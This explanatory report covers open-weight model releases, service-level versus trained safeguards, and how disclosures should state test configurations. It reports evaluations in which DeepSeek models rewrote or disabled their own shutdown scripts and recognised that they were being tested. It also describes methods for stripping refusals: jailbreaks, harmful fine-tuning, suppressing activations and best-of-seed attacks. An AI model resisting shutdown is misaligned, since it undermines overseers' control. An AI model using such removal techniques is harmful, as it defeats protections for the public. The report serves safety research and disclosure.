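# Open-weight model releases and which safety disclosures still mean something afterwards

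## What publishing model weights does to a developer's control

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs such as questions into useful outputs such as answers. Anyone who has the finished weights and owns or rents suitable computers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the public send requests to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control how people deal with the helper, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

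Developers release both kinds of model with safety disclosures, which are statements about a model's risks, tests, safeguards or incidents, or about the decision to release it. They usually publish these in a model card, a document released with the model that describes what it is, how it was tested and its limits. Longer versions are called system cards. Many of these statements are written for a model running on the developer's own servers. For example, a developer may truthfully write that a filter blocks questions about nerve agents. That is still true on the developer's website, but the filter doesn't come with the downloaded model, so the statement doesn't apply to a copy on someone else's machine.

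### Open weights, open source and the steps between

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few conditions on changing or redistributing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model, but not for training it. Specialists still disagree about which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source.

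The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treats openness as a matter of degree that depends on which components are released and under what licence. A developer's control over its model, though, depends on whether it has published the weights. Data and training code help outsiders study or rebuild a model, but outsiders need little more than the weights to run it.

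Bengio and colleagues arrange release options on a seven-step scale from closed to open. At the first step, the developer keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. At the second, people can use the model only through one application, such as the image generator Midjourney. The third step is access through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without receiving the weights, as OpenAI allows with GPT-5. At the fifth, users can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two steps add the training data and code, with some restrictions on use at the sixth, as with the language model BLOOM, and none at the seventh.

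Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places a break in this scale at the point where the weights become downloadable. Once they are, the developer can no longer change its filters, revoke access, watch usage or shut the model down. By contrast, a customer who fine-tunes GPT-5 through OpenAI's service may change its behaviour a great deal, but the altered model still runs on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can inspect it or switch it off.

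A developer can release a model first and publish its weights later. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 28 October 2026 and noted that its weights were not yet out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 4 November. Once a model's weights are published, other companies can offer it too. For example, the research group Epoch AI lists test results for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 as run by the company Fireworks, and for Z.AI's GLM-4.7 as run by Together. Such companies are hosts, as are the platforms that store weights for download. The developer's own service then exists alongside the hosts' services and private copies, and the developer's rules hold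 only on its own servers.

### Five controls on the day of publication

The developer of a hosted model controls who can use it. It can ask customers for identification, turn some away and reserve a risky capability for people it has vetted. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer choose who uses the model. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but enforcing it means finding the offender, whereas the developer could have refused that person access to a hosted model. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. A user who cannot afford the hardware can also turn to a host,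 which has its own account rules.

A typical filter is a classifier, a program that reads each request or answer and stops those it rates as dangerous. It runs beside the model on the operator's server and is not included in the download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer cannot apply classifiers universally once the weights are public. A service can also label everything its model produces as AI-made, using a watermark or metadata, but Tse and colleagues write that a local copy can run without this step. The downloaded weights do retain the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, although later modification can remove it.

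Monitoring lets a developer notice misuse and respond. Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests passed through a system it oversees. When someone runs a model on computers outside the developer's control, the developer has no logs of its use and can't ban the user's account.

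A developer can update a hosted model for every user at once, whether they want the update or not. After publishing the weights, the developer can only offer a corrected version. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can guarantee its adoption, and that products other companies have built on the old weights inherit the old flaws. Where many applications rely on a few base models, Tse and colleagues expect one unrepaired flaw to cause simultaneous failures in many places. Users may still welcome the developer's inability to force a change. AISI lists a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue among the benefits of open weights.

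The developer of a closed model can withdraw it by no longer serving it, after which nobody outside has access. If the weights are public, the developer can close its own service, delete its download page and ask hosts to remove the model. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A determined person can still look for a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere.

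### Why nobody can take the weights back

A downloaded model runs without the developer's permission or a connection to the developer's servers, and a copy works as well as the original. No register of copies exists. To undo a release, somebody would have to find and delete every copy, including those that users have renamed, altered or moved to offline disks.

Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any later time but cannot close an open one. If a researcher discovers a dangerous ability a month after launch, the developer of a closed model can add a filter, restrict the ability to vetted customers or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can issue a warning and train its next model differently, but it cannot change the existing copies. AISI describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when a model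 with dangerous capabilities is released with open weights.

Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to do serious harm, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Developers' controls can also hinder legitimate work. After agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with AI, but the safeguards on advanced closed models flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. It used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and said the opposite was at least as likely.

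Closed weights can also be stolen. The developer would then have as little control over the model as if it had published the weights, possibly without having taken any of the precautions that go with a planned release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Four things a disclosure can describe

A filter on the server and a trained refusal can look identical to the user, who in either case gets no answer. On the day after publication a downloaded copy still has the trained refusal and lacks the filter. A reader of a model card therefore needs to know what each statement is about, and there are four possibilities:

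- the service, meaning the model together with the filters, accounts, monitoring and staff around it;
- the weights, meaning what the model itself can do and tends to do, and how training made it so;
- the developer's decisions before release, such as which risks it weighed, whom it asked to test the model and why it went ahead;
- the use of the model afterwards, both what people do with it and what the developer wants them to do or avoid.

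Asking where someone would have to look to check a line helps to place it. The lines in the table are invented, in the style of a typical card.

| Line in the card | What it describes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "An input filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons." | The service | The filter on the operator's server |
| "We suspend accounts that repeatedly break our usage policy." | The service | The operator's account records |
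| "We removed texts on dangerous pathogens from the training data." | The weights | What a copy of the model knows about pathogens |
| "With all filters off, the model declines most requests to write malware." | The weights | The same requests, put to a copy |
| "The model solves beginners' tasks in our cyberattack tests and few of the expert ones." | The weights | The same tasks, given to a copy |
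| "Our safety board found that the model adds little to the risk from existing models, and approved its release." | The developer's decisions | The board's minutes and the evidence before it |
| "People mostly ask the model for help with programming." | The use of the model | A sample of real requests |
| "The model is not intended for medical diagnosis." | The use of the model | The products that people build with it |

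Some lines are hard to place. The line about training data also reports a decision, but it is listed under the weights because readers rely on it to find out what the model has not learned. "The model refuses nearly all harmful requests" is harder to place because it is unclear whether the testers had the filters switched on. The result describes the service if they did and the weights if they didn't. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which is one or more models plus other components, such as content filters and a chat window. If a developer reports a system's test result as the model's, the figure holds on the developer's own website but may not hold anywhere else.

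### Who publishes capable weights, and how far they trail

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Hedlin's September 2026 list includes Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Companies in other countries released weights that autumn. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, on 1 December. Companies decide whether to publish weights model by model. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b but sells GPT-5.5 only as a service, and Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 closed.

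Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by the time between a closed model first reaching the same score and the open-weight model's release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 29 May 2026 estimate by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that this lag has averaged four months since January. They also estimated the gap at 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

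Raschka's figures, from 3 December 2026, use a different index, by Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag had grown to 93 days when he wrote because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. Ergo was 175 days behind at release. Earlier flagships were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind, so these few releases show no steady trend. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not yet released.

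In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some only specialists could, and on complete attacks against simulated networks. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

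AISI did not claim that the narrowing would last. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in its records that April, and AISI left open whether open-weight models would repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. Barry's newer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

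The general figures probably make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, and *How far behind are open models* concludes from a comparison with private benchmarks that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that 60 per cent of the score rests on private tests or hidden answers, and gave more weight to practical tasks for AI agents. IT之家 reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one rose from 3 points to 12, or to 26 counting only weights that people could already download. The gap itself may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, gives nine months as a possible gap for Chinese models. It cites tighter US rules on renting advanced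 chips to Chinese companies, and measures by American developers that make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

AISI regards the gap as time to prepare. While it lasts, network defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download similarly capable models that lack a closed service's safeguards.

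## Safeguards that run on the developer's servers

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to write a program that breaks into a company's mail server. The request passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model, and the answer passes through more on the way back. Developers arrange these safeguards differently, but the route below is typical.

### The route of one request

The server first uses the login to identify the customer, and it rejects the request if the operator has suspended them. It also checks how many requests the account has sent in the past hour and whether the operator has vetted the customer for riskier work.

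Next, the server adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer usually doesn't see. These might include an instruction to decline requests for attack software. The model reads the instructions and the request as one text, so a system prompt works only as far as the model follows it.

An input filter rates each request. If the rating passes a threshold, the server refuses the request without passing it to the model. A stricter threshold stops more attackers who pose as security engineers, but it also blocks real engineers who want to test their own mail servers.

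If the request gets past the input filter, the model writes an answer, or declines because of its training. An output filter checks what the model has written and can stop or withdraw it. This catches some requests that looked harmless at first, such as a task presented as a scene in a novel where the answer contains working attack code.

Finally, the server logs the exchange. A customer can split the attack program into twenty innocent-looking questions that each pass both filters, and only a review of the account's history would reveal the plan. Developers also use these logs in their public reports on misuse. The logs have limits even on a closed service, since Tse and colleagues note that providers see little of what their customers go on to do with a model.

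The download contains only one of these six steps, the model. Whoever runs the copy can rebuild the others or leave them out.

| Step | Self-hosted copy | Third-party host |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | None, unless the person running the copy adds one | The host's own sign-up rules and terms |
| System prompt | The person running the copy writes it or leaves it out | The host or its customer writes it |
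| Input filter | None, unless the person running the copy adds one | The host may run a filter of its own choice |
| Model | The published weights, with their trained refusals, until somebody modifies them | The published weights, possibly in compressed form |
| Output filter | None, unless the person running the copy adds one | The host may run a filter of its own choice |
| Logging and review | Only the person running the copy can keep logs | The host may keep logs, which the developer doesn't see |

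The chip company NVIDIA (2026) is one such host. DeepSeek published the weights of its model V4 Pro 0813 on Hugging Face on 13 August 2026, and NVIDIA began offering the model as a trial service on its own site eleven days later. NVIDIA's terms of service govern the trial, and NVIDIA states on the model's page that it neither owns nor developed the model. Readers therefore cannot use DeepSeek's description of its own filters to judge any that NVIDIA may run.

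Organisations that run a model themselves have to provide their own safeguards. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise them to use several layers of control, including input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, limits on the number of requests and human oversight. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies recommend them partly because an operator can update a filter quickly, whereas retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. They also warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance. A host that compresses the weights to save money may therefore be serving a model with weaker protections under the same name.

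According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 also treats the guardrails on its service as a separate layer that complements the safety trained into the model's weights. A safety score for the whole service measures both layers at once.

### DeepSeek's R1 with and without risk control

DeepSeek reported both kinds of result for R1, the reasoning model whose weights it had released in January 2025. The company's paper on R1, published in *Nature* that September, describes an external risk control system on DeepSeek's service. The system checks each request against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions for judging the risk. The service can then withdraw the answer.

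The paper rates R1 alone as moderately safe, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 with risk control as considerably safer. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the risk control. They could build a similar system, since the weights of DeepSeek-V3 are also public, but the better rating doesn't apply to their copy until they do.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, later tested R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 from local weights, without DeepSeek's service around them. CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted tasks in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per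 cent for the American models.

The first range describes what a downloader gets, but the contrast with the American models is harder to interpret. Two of the four American models, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, are closed, so their developers' filters may have stopped some of the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a fairer comparison because its weights are public. It also fell within the low American range, so missing filters can't explain the whole difference.

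CAISI also found that V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights locally, without DeepSeek's server filters, and TechRepublic infers that the pattern is part of the model. A test through DeepSeek's website couldn't have shown whether the model or the filters caused it.

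### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed recent comparison is an assessment of V4 Pro 0813 that DeepSeek commissioned and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published on 25 November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them.

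Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) confirms both figures but states them more narrowly. In 40 per cent of "relevant cases", the model without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down. Those cases may not include every run, and Concordia AI's summary gives neither the number of relevant cases nor the number of runs.

The precision of the estimated effect depends heavily on the number of relevant cases. If there were 25 in each condition, the model rewrote the script in 10 cases without guardrails and 3 with guardrails. The guardrails' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 51 percentage points (a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 250 cases in each condition, the range would narrow to between 21 and 35 points.

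Concordia AI checked the logs for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, and often found them in the shutdown tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle it is meant to solve. The 40 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a self-hosted copy would resist shutdown in ordinary work. The comparison between the two conditions is more useful, provided the model recognised the tests about equally often in both.

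The shutdown test was a small part of the assessment, which covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI used both standard benchmarks and attacks on the model's safeguards. It compared V4 Pro 0813 with the version DeepSeek released in April and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

The results under attack are better evidence of what a downloader loses. Adaptive jailbreak attacks, in which the attacker changes approach according to how the model responds, lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. A company that read only the scores with guardrails and then ran the model without them would overestimate its protection against such attacks by that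 amount.

The guarded scores also affect how the model ranks. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 as safe as comparable open-weight models, or safer, when its guardrails were on. That ranking helps customers of the guarded service, but a company choosing which weights to download needs the ranking with every model's guardrails off. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) presented the results as a concern for companies that prefer to host their own models.

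Other findings carry over to a downloaded copy because they are about what the weights can do. Concordia AI judged that the model can help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Removing a filter doesn't make a model more skilled, but it does make the existing skills easier to use, which is why Concordia AI warns that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy.

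DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI states that the two agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) repeats these terms from a newspaper interview with Concordia AI, so it does not independently confirm them. Concordia AI also wrote its framework for open-weight models with a DeepSeek competitor, Z.AI, which developed GLM 5.3. Neither connection shows that the results are wrong, and unflattering results such as the shutdown figures make it less likely that the fee bought a favourable report.

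The tests were black-box, meaning Concordia AI sent requests through an API and worked from the answers without examining the weights. An unguarded API is a good substitute for a downloaded copy only if it serves exactly the published weights, with no filter or hidden system prompt. Testers can rule out these differences by running the downloaded weights on their own computers, as CAISI did with R1.

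### One closed model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also use different service-level safeguards to offer one closed model as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered in September 2026, have the same weights but different safeguards. Tests of the underlying model's capabilities apply to both products, but Mythos 5.1 may not refuse the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5.1.

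V4 Pro 0813 also comes in versions with and without safeguards, but anyone can download the version without them, so DeepSeek has to treat that version as the public release.

### What a safety score has to state

A score from a hosted service remains meaningful only if readers can tell which configuration produced it. The developer should name the version of the weights, say whether the testers used an API or a local copy, and list the filters and system prompt used. It should also report the score with every service-level safeguard turned off. The score with safeguards on is still worth publishing because it is the one that matters to customers of the developer's own service.

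Here is an invented line from a model card: "The model blocks 96 per cent of harmful requests." The following version, also invented, would still be useful to someone who downloads the model: "We sent 500 harmful requests to the published weights, with no filters and no system prompt, and the model refused 310. On our own service, with both filters on, 480 of the same requests received no harmful answer." The second version shows that a downloaded copy refuses 62 per cent of these requests and that the service adds 34 percentage points.

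Small differences in a model's instructions can matter as much as filters. Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model, when warned that shutdown was imminent, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. An operator could put such an instruction in its system prompt, which would not come with the weights. A model card that reported only the 2 per cent would mislead anybody who ran the model without the instruction.

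Fangcun AI tested the model through DeepSeek's public API and had no special access, so its results describe the service ordinary customers get. They don't show how much of the model's behaviour depended on safeguards DeepSeek may have been running. As in Concordia AI's tests, the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

DeepSeek has only recently begun to publish this kind of information regularly. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card for DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned no pre-release safety evaluations. DeepSeek's policy, published a year later, requires the company to test its more capable models without guardrails before releasing their weights.

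### Publishing the filter with the model

A developer can also publish filters, called companion classifiers, for others to run alongside its model. Meta has released the Llama Guard series, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a policy that the operator writes.

Anyone who downloads the model can switch the classifier off, and a person who wants to write malware has no reason to run a program that blocks it. They can also test different wordings on the published classifier until one passes, without risking an account ban. If the developer runs the same classifier on its own service, that wording may work there too.

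The person who runs a model is often not the person who misuses it. A bank that builds a customer assistant on downloaded weights wants to prevent misuse. Its customers can type whatever they like, but they can't switch off a filter on the bank's server. A ready-made classifier gives such an operator some of the protection that a hosted service would have provided. It is especially useful to small organisations, which may lack the staff and the examples of harmful requests needed to train their own.

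Concordia AI's results suggest that this protection can be substantial, although another classifier might do better or worse than the guardrails it tested. The operator must also pay for the extra computing and accept some false alarms, so not every honest operator will run a classifier.

A model card can count a companion classifier as a safeguard if it states that the classifier must be running. A claim such as "With the classifier running, the system blocks nine in ten of our test attacks" is useful to the bank, which can install the same classifier and repeat the test. The score without the classifier is the relevant one for estimating what a malicious downloader could do.

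## Safeguards trained into the weights

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may write malware when asked. In a later stage called refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals and adjust the weights until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. Many also have people or another model compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. The tendency to refuse is then in the same weights that produce every other answer.

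Refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier work that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that a little more training can revive. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) includes a method that needs no further training. It suppresses one pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, and the model then complies with dangerous requests more often.

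### One file, one refusal rate

A refusal rate is the share of a set of harmful requests that a model declines, and it applies only to the weights that were tested. If a developer reports that its published weights refuse 310 of 500 requests, anyone can download those weights and check by sending the same requests. Someone who then fine-tunes the model on a law firm's letters creates new weights, which might refuse 300 of the 500 requests or 50, and nobody knows until the test is repeated. The developer's figure is still true of the original, but anyone who repeats it on a derivative's download page is making an untested claim.

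Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They also list compression, merging and pruning (deleting part of the network) among the changes that can make a model less safe. An altered copy may also contain a hidden backdoor.

The refusal rate also depends on how testers word their requests, as Concordia AI showed by jailbreaking DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rate measured with plainly worded requests is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent user can get from even the unmodified weights.

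### Safety lost by accident

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and several co-authors showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that a model can lose some of its refusals when its owner fine-tunes it on harmless data. A likely reason is that the new training moves the weights towards the new task, while nothing in the new data keeps the old refusals in place.

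Researchers later found the same weakness in defences designed to last. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama 2 with such a defence on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working when they trained models on Wikipedia text.

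Dombrowski and colleagues describe how such an accident can reach other people. A company fine-tunes a model for its own purposes and publishes the result or offers it through an API, which gives malicious users a weakened model without their modifying anything. The researchers' toolkit includes sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless examples that developers can use to check for this effect before release. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its customer assistant can guard against the effect by rerunning the model developer's refusal test on the finished assistant.

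### How much the refusals hold back

Two models may both refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests even though one contains far more knowledge about weapons than the other. Dombrowski and colleagues account for this by measuring a "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

One estimate of dangerous capability multiplies two numbers. The first is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need. Accuracy is computed from the probability the model gives each answer, so it reflects the model's knowledge even when the model would refuse to answer. The second number is the share of openly dangerous requests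 that the model complies with, measured on a new set of 1,111 requests.

Suppose a small model answers 35 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and a large one 75 per cent, and that both comply with 10 per cent of dangerous requests before modification and 90 per cent after it. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score that rises by 0.28 for the small model, from 0.035 to 0.315, and by 0.60 for the large one, from 0.075 to 0.675. The large model's score rises more because its refusals, though no stronger than the small model's, were preventing more correct answers.

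Dombrowski and colleagues compared ten models from two families, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by suppressing the refusal pattern. The gap widened as the models grew. Suppressing the pattern reduced the quality of ordinary answers less than fine-tuning did, so an attacker doesn't necessarily have to accept a worse model to get a compliant one.

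The score is rough, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't check whether the answers to the dangerous requests are correct, and a model that knows nothing can still guess a quarter of the multiple-choice answers correctly. Guessing inflates small models' scores the most relative to what they know, so it can't explain why the gap grows with size. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Results from two 2024 model families are decent evidence that refusals conceal more capability in larger models, but they can't show how large the gap is for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

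A newer paper, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, includes a more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, and argues that tests of fine-tuning alone are incomplete. Someone who runs a private copy of a model can also manipulate its prompts or internal activity. Both methods take much less compute than retraining and leave the weights unchanged.

### Training against simulated attacks

If ordinary refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might try to train a model so that later tampering fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known method of this kind, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

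TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, for example one that makes it answer questions about bioweapons at random. In each round, the training program simulates a short fine-tuning attack and measures how much of the restricted knowledge the attack recovers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. A second part of the calculation penalises changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary text. With θ standing for the weights, the program looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

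λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of the attacker's success against θ) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities in θ)

The two λ values set the weight of each goal. Without the second term, the program could make the model safe by making it useless, since a model that produces only noise can't help anyone build a weapon.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, typically for 500 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, and guessing would score 25.

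| Restricted subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, average after attacks | Other subjects, original model | Other subjects, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On average, the attacks raised the TAR models' scores only a little, while a model trained with an older method, which started from a similar biosecurity score, went back up to 64.9. TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by 10.6 points, averaged over the three versions, which a developer competing on benchmark scores would find hard to accept. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary one.

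Qi and colleagues then repeated some of the attacks on the biosecurity model that Tamirisa's group had published. They ran three attacks five times each with the group's own code, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the training examples. The original results fell within the range of these runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60 per cent, close to the original Llama's. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more reliably.

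An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result, so the average result after attacks is the wrong figure to rely on. The number of attacks tested can also mislead. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks used the same approach and data with different settings. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. If so, it protects much less against attackers who know how to keep training stable than against those who train carelessly.

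Rosati and colleagues had earlier taken another approach in *Representation Noising* (2024). They trained a Llama 2 model so that its internal representations of harmful material resembled random noise, and reported that it still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reran the attack with the examples in random order. At two of the three training speeds, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as the same Llama without the defence.

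Rosati and colleagues had seen signs of this themselves. Their appendix reports that the defence held through three passes over the data with one random seed, but the same attack defeated it in a single pass with another seed. They call this sensitivity a limitation, though someone who read only the main results would have had no reason to expect it.

Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such work is worthless. A defence may still make attacks harder, and even one that only prevented accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would be useful to the bank and its customers. Its developer should then claim only that it protects against accidents.

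### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, usually by training it further to do badly on a "forget set" of texts while preserving its performance on everything else. The usual evidence of success is a low score on questions about the removed subject. But a model could score low either because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer produces it under the test conditions.

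Qi and colleagues propose a test for whether training has erased a piece of information. If it has, further training on material that doesn't contain the information can't bring it back. The TAR model failed this test when they fine-tuned it on biology texts from the set it was supposed to retain, and most of its score on the restricted questions returned. The Llama 2 model that recovered after 100 harmless examples failed in the same way.

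Sometimes the safeguards could be bypassed without retraining the model. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on biosecurity questions in the benchmark's standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama's normal chat format and read the full written answers, the score rose above 45 per cent. A later version no longer had this weakness but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

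Other unlearning methods did no better in Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison. One, RMU, lowered the biosecurity score from 70.5 to 31.2 per cent, but the attacks raised it again to an average of 64.9. Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful examples, but the best hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

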